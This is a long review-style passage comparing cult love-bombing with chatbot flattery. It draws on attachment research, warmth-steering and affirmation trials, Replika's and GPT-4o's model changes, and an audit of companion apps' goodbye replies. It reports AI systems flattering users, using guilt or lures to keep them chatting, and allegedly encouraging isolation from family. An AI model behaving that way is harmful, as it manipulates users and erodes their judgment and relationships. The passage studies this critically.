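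This finding supports the *gain-loss theory of interpersonal attraction*. According to this theory, we respond more to changes in how rewarding someone is than to a constant level of reward, so we like someone best if their opinion of us rises and least if it falls.

*Interpersonal Attraction in Relation to the Loss-Gain Hypothesis* (1996) only partly supported the earlier result. People were again more attracted to someone when a bad impression gave way to a good one than when the reverse happened, but they were most attracted when the impression was good throughout. Both studies fit the idea that rising approval attracts people more than falling approval. Their results differ on whether it also attracts people more than steady approval, which is the comparison that matters for chatbots.

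The theory doesn't fit love-bombing well. Groups that love-bomb start with affection and turn cold later, which is the order that people like least, so withdrawal should make members like the group less. It could still make them more attached, since the women in Dutton and Painter's study remained attached to men who had treated them terribly, but greater liking couldn't be the reason. The theory fits better if the group becomes warm again, because the member then experiences a gain. A group that repeats the cycle can provide many such gains.

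If Aronson and Linder were right, a user would be more pleased by a chatbot that criticized his first draft and praised his third than by one that praised him from the first message. Praise from a critic may be more convincing because the critic can evidently tell good work from bad. Winning over someone who was unimpressed may also be satisfying. Neither explanation involves withdrawal. A good teacher criticizes weak work and praises improvement without ever being cold to her pupils.

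### Conditional and unconditional regard

The American psychotherapist Carl Rogers thought that people do best when they receive unconditional positive regard, meaning acceptance that doesn't depend on what they do. In 1951 he proposed that parents who make their regard conditional undermine their children's self-esteem and make it harder for them to explore and to regulate themselves.

In *The Emotional Costs of Parents' Conditional Regard*, Assor, Roth and Deci (2004) contrast this with the learning-theory view that conditional affection is a system of rewards and punishments that should produce whatever behaviour the parents want. They asked 110 university students how much each parent's affection had depended on hiding fear and anger, being considerate, doing well at school and doing well at sport. The students also reported how they currently behaved and how they felt about it.

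Both sides were partly right. Students who remembered more conditional affection tended to behave as their parents had wanted, except at school, but the correlations reached only 0.32. They also felt an inner compulsion to behave that way (correlations up to 0.53) and were more resentful of their parents (up to 0.51), and their satisfaction after a success often didn't last. In five of six analyses, the compulsion accounted for the link between conditional affection and behaviour.

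The questionnaire combined giving extra affection for success with taking affection away for failure. *The Emotional and Academic Consequences of Parental Conditional Regard* (Roth, Assor and colleagues, 2009) separated the two in studies of 169 and 156 Israeli adolescents. Taking affection away predicted resentment towards parents, which predicted difficulty managing negative emotions.

This research gives little support to the idea that withdrawal creates a bond. Assor and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which infants whose parents withdrew love were more likely to obey them, but also more likely to avoid them. Withdrawal may be better at making people obedient than attached, which would suit a group that wants its members to spend their days raising money.

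However, none of these studies measured attachment, and a child can resent a parent and still cling to them. The results are also correlations, and the students' reports of their childhoods depend on memory.

Rogers's theory concerns acceptance of the person, which is different from constant praise of their ideas, so it doesn't favour a chatbot just because it always praises its users. A man whose chatbot calls all his business plans brilliant doesn't learn how it would treat him after calling one bad. A friend who tells him a plan is hopeless and then stays for supper gives him better evidence that he is accepted.

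Praise of ideas may have some of the harmful effects of conditional regard. In an experiment that Assor and colleagues cite, people became more defensive when others liked them for their achievements than when others liked them for their personal qualities. A user who depends on hearing his ideas are brilliant may similarly feel he has to keep producing them.

Some chatbot messages sound more like the unconditional regard Rogers described. ChatGPT, for example, told Austin Gordon that he could keep talking to it no matter what he did. But a therapist who practises unconditional regard notices a client's faults and accepts the client anyway, whereas a sycophantic chatbot may endorse the faults. Experiments on affirmation suggest that many users don't feel the difference.

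### Three weeks of constant affirmation

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 people in total. The researchers made two chatbots by giving the same version of GPT-4o different instructions. The affirming chatbot supported users' views and reasoning, while the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides. Because GPT-4o tends to agree with people even when not told to, the researchers then removed any validating language from the neutral chatbot's answers. Both chatbots had the same instructions about tone, so any difference between them should come from affirmation rather than friendliness.

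In the first experiment, 228 people described a personal problem and rated how much they would want different kinds of support from someone close to them or from a chatbot. They valued understanding, care and recognition of their strengths much more from a person. In the second, 391 people discussed a problem with one of the two chatbots. Those who used the affirming one felt they got more emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and more support for their self-esteem (by 0.73), but no more useful information. The chatbot had only been told to affirm their views, yet they experienced this as understanding and care. This suggests that people may not separate approval of their views from acceptance of them as people.

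The third experiment tested whether a single conversation with a chatbot changes what people expect from those close to them. After talking to one of the chatbots, 592 people thought about discussing the same problem with a friend, relative or partner. Those who had used the affirming chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand, and felt more strongly that they had already discussed the problem enough.

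The fourth experiment is the most relevant to withdrawal because it lasted three weeks and the affirmation never stopped. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to the affirming chatbot, the neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. The topics involved questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical support could do some harm.

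Over the three weeks, people felt increasingly understood by both the affirming and the neutral chatbot. This feeling started higher and rose more steeply with the affirming chatbot, even though it remembered nothing between conversations. The feeling should have faded if constant affirmation quickly lost its effect. But people's mood and certainty after each conversation stayed flat or declined slightly, so the effect of affirmation did not grow stronger on every measure. The rise with the neutral chatbot suggests that some of the increase came from repeated conversation itself.

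The affirming chatbot had small effects on how people regarded others. Participants still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but their preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale than in the neutral group. This difference appeared early and lasted. They were also less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. At that size, a random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random person from the affirming group about 56% of the time.

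The drop in satisfaction seems to have come from participants comparing the people in their lives with the chatbot. The neutral group felt better understood by those people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but in the affirming group the gap was only 0.13. The narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the effect on satisfaction, although this kind of analysis can't prove that it caused the drop.

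People with the affirming chatbot and those in the neutral group spent about the same amount of time with others and felt about equally well understood by them. The affirming chatbot's users were no less intellectually humble than the neutral group and no more likely to rate themselves above the average person. Their emotional wellbeing was also no different.

The main effects were no stronger in people with weaker social networks, which is a problem for the third view. Galanter found that guests with weaker outside ties were more likely to join the Unification Church, so one might expect lonely people to respond more to an affirming chatbot. But changing someone's preference by a third of a point takes much less than persuading them to give up their career, and personal circumstances may matter only for the larger change.

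In the fifth experiment, 500 people exchanged three messages with each of the affirming, neutral and challenging chatbots, without knowing which was which. When they chose one to continue with, 54.6% picked the affirming chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who did were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. This shows that many people choose affirmation when they have an alternative, but the conversations were too short to show how long they would stay with their choice.

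The experiments tested affirmation of people's views, which is broader than flattery, and did not measure attachment directly. Willingness to ask a chatbot for advice is related to turning to it for comfort, but a person can take its advice every day and not miss it when it's gone. The results suggest that constant affirmation can keep its appeal for at least three weeks. However, no group's affirmation became unpredictable or stopped, so the experiments don't show whether withdrawal would have made people more attached.

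### Warmth in measured doses

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured attachment more directly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In spring 2025, nearly 2,000 British adults talked to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five levels of warmth. They also assigned half the participants to discuss personal matters and the other half government policy.

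The researchers controlled the model's warmth with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations as it reads and writes. They found these numbers by training on thousands of pairs of warm and cold answers. They used five doses, from −1 (subtracting the full vector) to +1 (adding it), in steps of 0.5. At +1, the model joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of its own and showed an interest in the user. At −1, it was cold and formal. An ordinary instruction to be warm or cold can fail if the user asks the chatbot to behave differently, but the steering vector held up well against such requests.

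The typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as a dose of +0.28, so the middle of the range resembles what people use. The doses also changed the chatbot's humour and how much it talked about itself, so they did not vary flattery alone. But warmer versions were much more sycophantic in separate tests, so they probably flattered people more.

The table compares the two warm doses with the two cold ones, using scales from 0 to 100.

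| Measure | Average difference, warm minus cold | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Warm versions became less engaging, cold ones more |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could be chance) | Little change |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with more warmth |
| Sadness when the conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with more warmth |

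The warm chatbots were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Over the same month, people who used the warm chatbots became sadder about the conversations ending. Liking and attachment therefore moved in opposite directions, which would be hard to explain if attachment were just a stronger form of liking.

Participants reported their sadness each Friday by rating a single statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Most of the increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose the chatbot for good. Distress at losing someone is a sign of attachment, and it is much easier to see when a loss is near, so withdrawal may reveal an attachment that already exists. People who study only relationships in which affection has stopped could easily mistake that distress for evidence that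 the withdrawal created the attachment.

Some participants may have been sad that the study was ending, whatever they felt about the chatbot, because they were paid to take part and 93% said they had enjoyed it. That could explain why sadness also increased among people with cold chatbots. It is less likely to explain why people with warm chatbots were sadder, because Kirk and colleagues assigned the doses at random and everyone lost the same income.

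At the end of the study, participants could take extra time to say goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of a separate group who had talked to a chatbot only once. People who said goodbye had also reported much more sadness than those who didn't. But participants with warm chatbots were not reliably more likely to say goodbye than those with cold ones, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest version. Of the people who said goodbye to that version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with no more than 3.5% at any other level of warmth, presumably because the chatbot replied coldly.

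Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a warmth dose of +0.5 and were lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a chatbot makes people uncomfortable when it shows too much emotion or claims to have lived a life.

The researchers also looked for people who came to like the chatbot less while becoming sadder about losing it, which they regard as a sign of dependency. They found this pattern in 23% of participants. If liking and sadness had each gone up or down at random, 25% would have shown it, so the difference between groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. When the warm chatbot also discussed personal matters, it was one more for every 11.

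Participants felt more understood over time in the American trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, but less understood in the British one. The trials used different models, and the American participants always discussed personal problems, whereas half the British ones debated policy. The British measure also included feeling connected to the chatbot, a feeling that may fade as the novelty wears off. Nobody yet knows which result is more typical of people who use a chatbot for months.

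### Which predictions survive

The claim that attachment requires withdrawal now looks doubtful. The warm chatbots in the British trial stayed warm throughout, yet their users became sadder about losing them than users of the cold chatbots did, even as the warm chatbots became less engaging. The difference was a modest 6 points out of 100, but the second view predicted no difference, because on that view constant warmth produces only fondness and habit. Still, feeling sad at the end of a month of short chats is far from regarding a chatbot as family, as Lonnie DiNello does.

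Supporters of the claim that attachment needs withdrawal could reply that the end of the study was itself a withdrawal. But almost any relationship can end, so by that standard almost all of them involve withdrawal. The claim would then no longer distinguish a cult from a chatbot or a summer camp.

Withdrawal may still make attachment stronger or harder to escape, since neither trial tested this weaker claim. Dutton and Painter's findings still support it for people who have suffered abuse. It also remains possible, as learning theory predicts, that users who were praised unpredictably will keep going back for longer after the praise stops, whether or not they are more attached.

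The first view has some support, since warmth increased the signs of attachment without a human recruiter or any later coldness. But the warmest chatbot did worse than a moderately warm one, so we can't assume that more affection produces more attachment. The intense praise that Singer describes might put people off if it came from a machine.

The third view has some support too. In the British trial, discussing personal matters instead of policy increased people's reliance on the chatbot by 8.6 points, while warmth increased it by only 2.7. Someone who talks about her troubles with a rather formal chatbot every day might therefore come to rely on it more than someone who discusses tax policy with a warm one.

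### An experiment on withdrawal

A fuller test than a simple comparison of steady and erratic warmth would last months instead of weeks. It would need at least five groups, whose chatbots were equally capable and equally polite:

- one that praises every message;
- one that praises one message in four, at random;
- one that praises exactly every fourth message;
- one that praises every message for three months and then stops;
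- one that never praises.

The second and third groups would get the same amount of praise, so any difference between them would come from unpredictability. Without the third group, researchers couldn't tell whether people responded to the unpredictability or just to less praise. The first and fourth groups would use identical chatbots for three months, so any later difference would come from the withdrawal. The last group would show how much attachment develops without praise.

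Researchers could suspend everyone's access for a week after three months and again after six, checking for the three signs of attachment each time. If withdrawal creates or strengthens attachment, the fourth group should miss its chatbot more than the first group does during the six-month suspension, but not during the three-month one. If steady praise is enough, the first group should already miss its chatbot more than the unpraised group does at three months. If people's circumstances matter most, the groups should differ from each other much less than lonely and sociable people differ within each group.

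The experiment would need nearly 2,000 people, or about 390 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups. That is about the size of the effects on advice-seeking and social satisfaction in the American trial. The British trial kept 1,820 people to the end, but it lasted only four weeks. It also paid participants to talk to the chatbot, so researchers could not tell who would have sought it out without being paid.

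A longer study could pay people only for answering surveys and let them use the chatbot as much as they liked. Some would stop using it, probably more in the groups that received little praise or whose praise had ended. Those who remained in these groups would be the people who liked the chatbot most, so surveying only them would make erratic praise seem to create more attachment than it did. The researchers would therefore have to keep surveying everyone, including people who quit after a week.

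## Whether chatbot praise is really never withdrawn

A chatbot's affection can stop overnight if the company replaces its model or instructions, even though the chatbot doesn't sulk. Replika and OpenAI have both made changes after which many users felt that a partner or friend had turned cold or died. If these changes affect users the way a group's coldness affects a doubting member, the second view's main contrast between love-bombing and chatbots no longer holds.

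### Replika's change of 2023

On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content on the app. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company responded by tightening its age checks and removing erotic role-play, a paid feature for flirting and exchanging sexual messages with a companion. The changes applied to all users, although the order concerned only Italy. Companions that used to take part now replied "let's change the subject". On 24 March Replika's parent company, Luka, let people who had joined before 1 February go back to the earlier version.

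De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Reddit communities about Replika, written in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 25% of the daily total before the change to 38% after it, while the total quadrupled. The negative share did not rise at the same time of year in 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the increase went beyond users' usual complaints. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, although that was still only 0.65% of posts.

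Some users were angry about money, and posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. To see how much of the reaction was grief, the researchers read 100 posts their software had classified as sad. In 60, the writer was sad about changes to the companion, and 40 linked the sadness to losing it altogether.

In a separate survey, 120 Replika users imagined losing their companion and six other things, including a favourite app, a favourite brand and a pet. They expected to be as disappointed at losing the app as at losing the companion (both about 75 out of 100). But they expected to mourn the companion more than anything except the pet (averages of 64 for the companion, 75 for the pet and 47 for the brand). This suggests that they expected to feel more than a customer's annoyance. However, the researchers recruited them through Replika's official Reddit and Discord channels, with help from its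 chief executive, so they were probably keener than most users. They were also predicting their grief, and people may be bad at that.

The researchers then tested whether coldness alone would cause grief. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Some read that their companion thought and acted as before, while others read that it had lost interest in deep conversation and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Expected mourning averaged 8 out of 100 with no change and 51 with the colder companion, or 39 if the company offered to restore the old version. The colder companion still existed and worked, so these users expected to mourn the loss of its affection.

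In a similar experiment with 302 users, the companion became able to talk to more than 8,000 people at once and to be in love with over 600 of them. Expected mourning was 40, compared with 21 when the companion had only become better at language. The user was no longer special to the companion, even though it had not become any colder. A workshop guest who received a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend" might feel something similar when they saw another guest get one a week later.

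### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Users complained that the new model had forgotten their rapport and could not follow the private language they had developed with the old one, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

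OpenAI's own explanation was more practical. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) said it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move uses such as "creative ideation" to other models, and because they preferred its style. It also announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* adds that business customers could keep it in their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April.

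OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That share understates how many people wanted it, because users without a paid plan could not choose it.

GPT-5's greater emotional distance was partly deliberate. Wu notes that OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among the model's improvements over GPT-4o. After reducing the warmth for everyone, the company proposed to make it a setting. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised a version with a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o, and said it would act like a friend "only if you want".

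### What the #keep4o protests reveal

People who objected to losing GPT-4o posted under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts, written between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, with some doing both. Most posts fitted none of the study's categories, and two-thirds of the 611 that did expressed attachment.

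Several of Lai's examples show signs of attachment. One user wrote that GPT-4o "brings me comfort and calms me down". Another had named the chatbot Hugh and wished for a chance to say goodbye. A third rejected a substitute, writing, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Someone who had used the chatbot only out of habit would have had little reason to refuse a newer version.

Not all the anger came from attachment. Posts that complained of losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to talk about users' rights (28% compared with 15%), but they were not reliably more likely to express grief or betrayal.

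Wu's study covers a longer period and includes 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, 31% mentioned the model's style or the quality of its answers, and 28% mentioned the lack of an equal replacement. A post could count under two headings. Wu sorted the posts with another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, and had only preliminary checks of its reliability.

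Posting peaked around the retirement in February, although OpenAI had given two weeks' notice. *Disrupted Companionship*, a 2026 study, cites research in which warning people before an AI interaction ended reduced their feelings of loss, especially if they were strongly attached. The February protests don't contradict this, because the number of posts measures how much people campaigned, not how much each person grieved.

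The share of posts that express attachment also depends heavily on whose posts a researcher collects. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) gathered 150 posts in the two days after the removal and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese ones but only 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to culture, but nearly a third of the English posts were jokes, memes or otherwise hard to classify. These figures don't measure the share of all GPT-4o users who were attached, since people who didn't mind the change had little reason to post about it.

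### Why grief does not show that flattery caused the bond

Some of these users were clearly distressed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a comparison of posts about the two changes. Replika's change produced more sadness and more talk of losing the companion completely. On both apps, users who described the chatbot as an attachment partner, whom one would expect to have the strongest bond, were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to long for the old version.

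But grief shows only that a bond existed, not how it formed. A widow may miss a husband who never complimented her. When Replika removed erotic role-play, its users lost sexual intimacy, whether or not the companion still praised them. GPT-4o's users lost its flattery, but also its style, a shared history and a tool they had learned to use well.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an over-flattering update to GPT-4o, reducing the flattery but keeping the model. Many users had been complaining that the excessive flattery made the chatbot unusable. In August, when OpenAI removed the whole model, users protested that they had lost a friend. This contrast is slight evidence against flattery as the main cause of attachment, though the flattering update had lasted only days, so users had little time to become attached to it.

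Users often said that the newer models had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this by giving GPT-4o and two later OpenAI models the same scripted messages from people in distress. The researchers scored 2,100 replies from 1 to 10, and the models' average empathy scores were nearly the same, between 8.73 and 8.83. The models differed most clearly in safety. GPT-5-mini, the newest of the three, was better than GPT-4o at detecting a crisis but more likely to give advice that should come from a professional.

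If empathy did not change, users may have been missing flattery, a familiar manner or their shared history. The study can't show which, because it measured none of these. It also tested GPT-5-mini instead of the full GPT-5, prompted every model to be warm, and scored the replies with an automated system owned by the researchers' company. That system gave nearly every reply a 9, so it may have missed differences that a regular user would notice at once.

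The British trial of warmer and colder chatbots came closer to showing that flattery causes such sadness. But the extra sadness with warm versions was far milder than what Lai's protesters describe, so flattery may have contributed to their grief without causing most of it.

### Forgetting, rerouting and keeping score

The affection a chatbot expresses can also change from one conversation to the next, even if the product stays the same. Unless the company saves notes about a user, the chatbot starts each new chat without any record of the last one. A woman who described her divorce on Tuesday may have to explain it again on Wednesday.

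People in relationships with chatbots notice smaller changes too. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for such people, found that in 22% of discussions about models, users reported that a companion's personality had drifted within the same version. One user wrote that after time away "he feels kinda...different?" Some of this drift may be imaginary, because chatbots' answers vary partly at random, but a user who worries about it still can't count on steady warmth. But participants in the American trial of constant affirmation felt increasingly understood by a chatbot that remembered nothing between conversations, so forgetting may hurt mainly those who expect the chatbot to remember.

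OpenAI has also switched models depending on the topic. On 2 September 2025, Wu reports, the company said it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, "regardless of which model a person first selected". Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the switch could happen mid-chat when the subject became sensitive or emotional. A user who had chosen GPT-4o for its warmth could therefore lose access to it just as he began to talk about his distress. Keeman and Keeman's scores suggest that the replacement need not be less empathetic, but the user might still find it unfamiliar.

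Some companion characters openly make their affection depend on how the user behaves. Users of Ani, an animated character in xAI's Grok app, describe a score that rises when they please her and falls when they are rude, with more intimate behaviour at higher levels. Their descriptions are weaker evidence than published rules would be. Dating games have used similar scores for decades, and players generally know they are playing for points.

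### Replies to a goodbye

Companion apps can also make it unpleasant to leave, often by showing more affection. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps respond to a goodbye. In 200 conversations with each app, they had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, then sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now".

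In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used guilt, pressure or lures to keep the user talking. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never did this, so a companion app can evidently respond to a goodbye without such tactics. The audit doesn't show whether the other companies planned these replies or their models learned them in training.

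The researchers then tested such replies on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies, assigned at random. In another, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards (average) | Intention to stop using the app (out of 100) |
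|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 3.6 | 43 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 48 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 1.5 | 60 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.9 | 70 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 1.6 | 74 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one. The promise of one more thing worked best, keeping them for 98 seconds on average instead of 16, and it caused no more resentment than a neutral goodbye. The needy and forceful replies did cause resentment, and people who read them were much more inclined to warn others about the app, averaging 62 and 67 out of 100 compared with 35 for the neutral reply.

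People who stayed did so mostly out of curiosity or anger, and neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect. In 75% of the conversations that continued, people repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they replied politely. One participant told the chatbot, "You take care of yourself too."

These replies are poor evidence of attachment. The promise of one more thing worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, so it seems to work without a bond. The experiments also allowed only ten extra minutes, and nobody checked whether people came back the next day. Someone who had used a companion for a year might react differently to being told that the companion needed them, perhaps with more guilt and less anger.

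### How a group's coldness differs

In the pattern that critics of cults describe, a group turns cold when a member doubts or disobeys and becomes warm again when she complies. What matters is how much the warmth depends on her behaviour:

dependence = chance of warmth if she complies − chance of warmth if she doubts

Suppose a group's members are friendly to a recruit 90% of the time when she does as they ask, but only 20% of the time after she voices a doubt. The dependence of their warmth on her obedience is the difference between these rates, 0.7, and she will soon learn to keep her doubts to herself. Suppose instead that a product update makes a companion chatbot friendly to all users 20% of the time, down from 90%. The drop is just as large, but the dependence is zero because obedient and defiant users lose the same amount. Both can learn only that the company can change the companion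 whenever it likes.

| Case | What reduces the warmth | What restores it |
|---|---|---|
| A cult's coldness | Doubt or disobedience | Compliance |
| Replika in 2023 | A company decision | A company decision, for people who had joined early enough |
| GPT-4o in August 2025 | A new model | Public protest, then a paid subscription |
| Rerouted conversations | An emotional or sensitive message | Possibly a change of subject |
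| A forgotten conversation | A new chat | Explaining everything again |
| An affection score | Behaviour that displeases the character | Behaviour that pleases it |

When users complained loudly about losing GPT-4o, OpenAI gave it back. This is almost the opposite of what happens in cults, where a member who complained in public would expect the group to become even colder.

Users also blamed the company rather than the chatbot. Replika's users demanded refunds while writing fondly about the companions they remembered, and one of Lai's protesters addressed Altman by name: "This feels cruel, Sam." In Stein's theory, a follower is trapped because the leader both frightens and comforts her, whereas these users could be furious with the company and stay loyal to the chatbot.

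Rerouting is more like a cult's coldness than a product update is, because it depends on what the user says. OpenAI describes it as a safety measure, and nobody at the company is asking for obedience. But a user who wants to keep his favourite model might learn to hide his distress from it, as a recruit learns to hide her doubts. An affection score is closer still to what a cult does, since it rewards particular behaviour, though usually attention and compliments rather than giving up a career or a family. With the goodbye messages, the chatbot also responds to the user's behaviour, but by showing more affection when she tries to leave.

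Micky Small's experience at the beach is harder to classify. By sunset on 27 April 2025, the soulmate ChatGPT had promised her had not come, so she asked it what had happened. By her account, in an NPR article that OPB republished, the chatbot switched from Solara's voice to its generic one and apologised if it had led her to expect anything in real life. It then switched back to Solara's voice, told her that her soulmate wasn't ready and praised her courage in going.

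This resembles the cycle that Dutton and Painter describe, because the chatbot's comfort relieved distress that the chatbot had caused. But the coldness was not a punishment, since Small had done exactly what Solara asked and the change of voice followed a reasonable question. She kept believing, and on 24 May she went to a Los Angeles bookshop for a second meeting. When nobody came there either, she confronted the chatbot. It said that it had broken her heart twice, and this time its answer did not draw her back in.

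The chatbot's cold reply at the beach was also the honest one. If it had kept replying that way, Small might never have gone to the bookshop. She still uses chatbots, but when she feels one drawing her in, she forces it back into what she calls "assistant mode".

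## What the attachment leads people to do

Micky Small went to a beach and then to a bookshop because a chatbot had told her to, and nobody stood to gain from either trip. For four years, Barbara Underwood raised money for the people who had encouraged her attachment to the Unification Church. Even if love-bombing and chatbot flattery created the same attachment, they might lead people to very different lives, because recruiters want something specific from a recruit and have a way of getting it.

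### What affection does for a recruiter

The sociologist John Lofland studied the church's recruiting twice. In the early 1960s the church was an obscure sect on the American West Coast, and its members recruited clumsily and often by luck. A decade later Lofland thought they had become remarkably effective, although most of their guests still went home. In *Becoming a World-Saver Revisited* (1977), he divided the new method into five stages: picking up, hooking, encapsulating, loving and committing.

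Picking up is the first contact, when a member starts talking to a stranger and invites him to dinner. Hooking takes place at the dinner, where a member looks after the guest, shows an interest in him and suggests a weekend in the country. There the group encapsulates him by filling his day with lectures, songs and games. The group's affection is strongest in the loving stage, when he begins to want to belong. In the committing stage he stays and gradually takes up the members' work of raising money and finding recruits. Edwards went through all five stages in about a month. Galanti left before anyone could ask her to commit.

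The affection mainly keeps people from leaving. A guest who has gone home hears no more lectures, and nobody can ask him to give up his job. Most of the guests in Galanter's study left after two days, so they missed the remaining 19 days of teaching. If kindness persuades a few more guests to stay for the third day, the group has more people to teach, even when the kindness changes nobody's beliefs.

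In 1965, Lofland and Rodney Stark proposed seven conditions for conversion. Three concerned the person's outlook: lasting tension, a religious approach to problems and a sense of being a religious seeker. The others were a turning point in life, a bond with at least one member, weak or neutralised ties to outsiders, and intensive interaction with the group. In *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, Greil and Rudy (1984) compared ten case studies of groups as different as the Mormons and a UFO cult, and concluded that only the bond and the intensive interaction seemed indispensable.

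Greil and Rudy's evidence was rough, because the ten studies measured the conditions in different ways and they often had to take a researcher's word that a group did or didn't fit. One of the studies, of the Buddhist movement Nichiren Shoshu, found that only intensive interaction was essential. Even a necessary condition may not be enough, since Galanter's later dropouts felt close to the church and left anyway.

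A chatbot can supply something like both conditions, since people form bonds with it and some talk to it for ten hours a day. But Greil and Rudy had in mind interaction with members of a group, who already held a belief and wanted the newcomer to share it.

### Separation from earlier friends

The psychologists Philip Zimbardo and Cynthia Hartley proposed a recruitment model that places more emphasis on what the newcomer leaves behind. Its four phases are life before contact, recruitment, indoctrination and conversion. In the indoctrination phase, once the prospect has accepted a first invitation, perhaps to a dinner or a film, members use more sustained persuasion and try harder to detach him from friends, values and knowledge that don't fit the group's way of life. They invite him to join if he accepts a larger part in the group or finds that going back to his old life no longer satisfies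 him.

Separation helps the group by removing people who might argue with the newcomer and by making the life he could return to less attractive. Galanter's finding that joiners had weaker ties outside the church fits this, although those ties may have been weak before the workshop began. Zimbardo and Hartley's own data can't settle the matter. They surveyed 1,000 high-school students around San Francisco, 54% of whom said a cult recruiter had approached them at least once. The survey covered the first contact and the students' openness to another, but didn't follow anyone into a group.

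A chatbot can't drive its user to a camp in the mountains or sit beside him at every meal, so it can only separate him from other people through what it writes and the time it takes up. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI claim that ChatGPT encouraged users to keep away from their families, which is close to what Zimbardo and Hartley describe. The second effect, dissatisfaction with one's old life, may not require such encouragement. The people Ibrahim and colleagues assigned to an affirming chatbot became slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions. However, they didn't see other people less, and the change was much smaller than coming to find one's old life unbearable.

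Greil and Rudy's review suggests that separation isn't always necessary. Some of the groups they compared let members keep their jobs, families and respectability. If people can convert to a religion while living at home, a chatbot may be able to change what they do without isolating them.

### Apologies people did not want to make

The best evidence that chatbot flattery can affect what people do comes from two experiments that Cheng and colleagues reported in an October 2025 preprint and published in 2026. The experiments concern quarrels, where a person who gets bad advice may lose a friend.

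In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from Reddit. Other Reddit users had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had not. Each participant read an answer that either defended the writer or agreed with the other Reddit users. In the second experiment, 800 people described a real conflict from their past and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unacceptable.

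Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and whether they would apologise, do something to make things better or change something about themselves. They also rated the chatbot. The table compares the ratings from people who used the sycophantic version with those from people who used the critical one.

| Rating | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Having been in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
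| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Quality of the chatbot's answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Trust in its competence | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Trust in its moral character | 6% higher | 9% higher |
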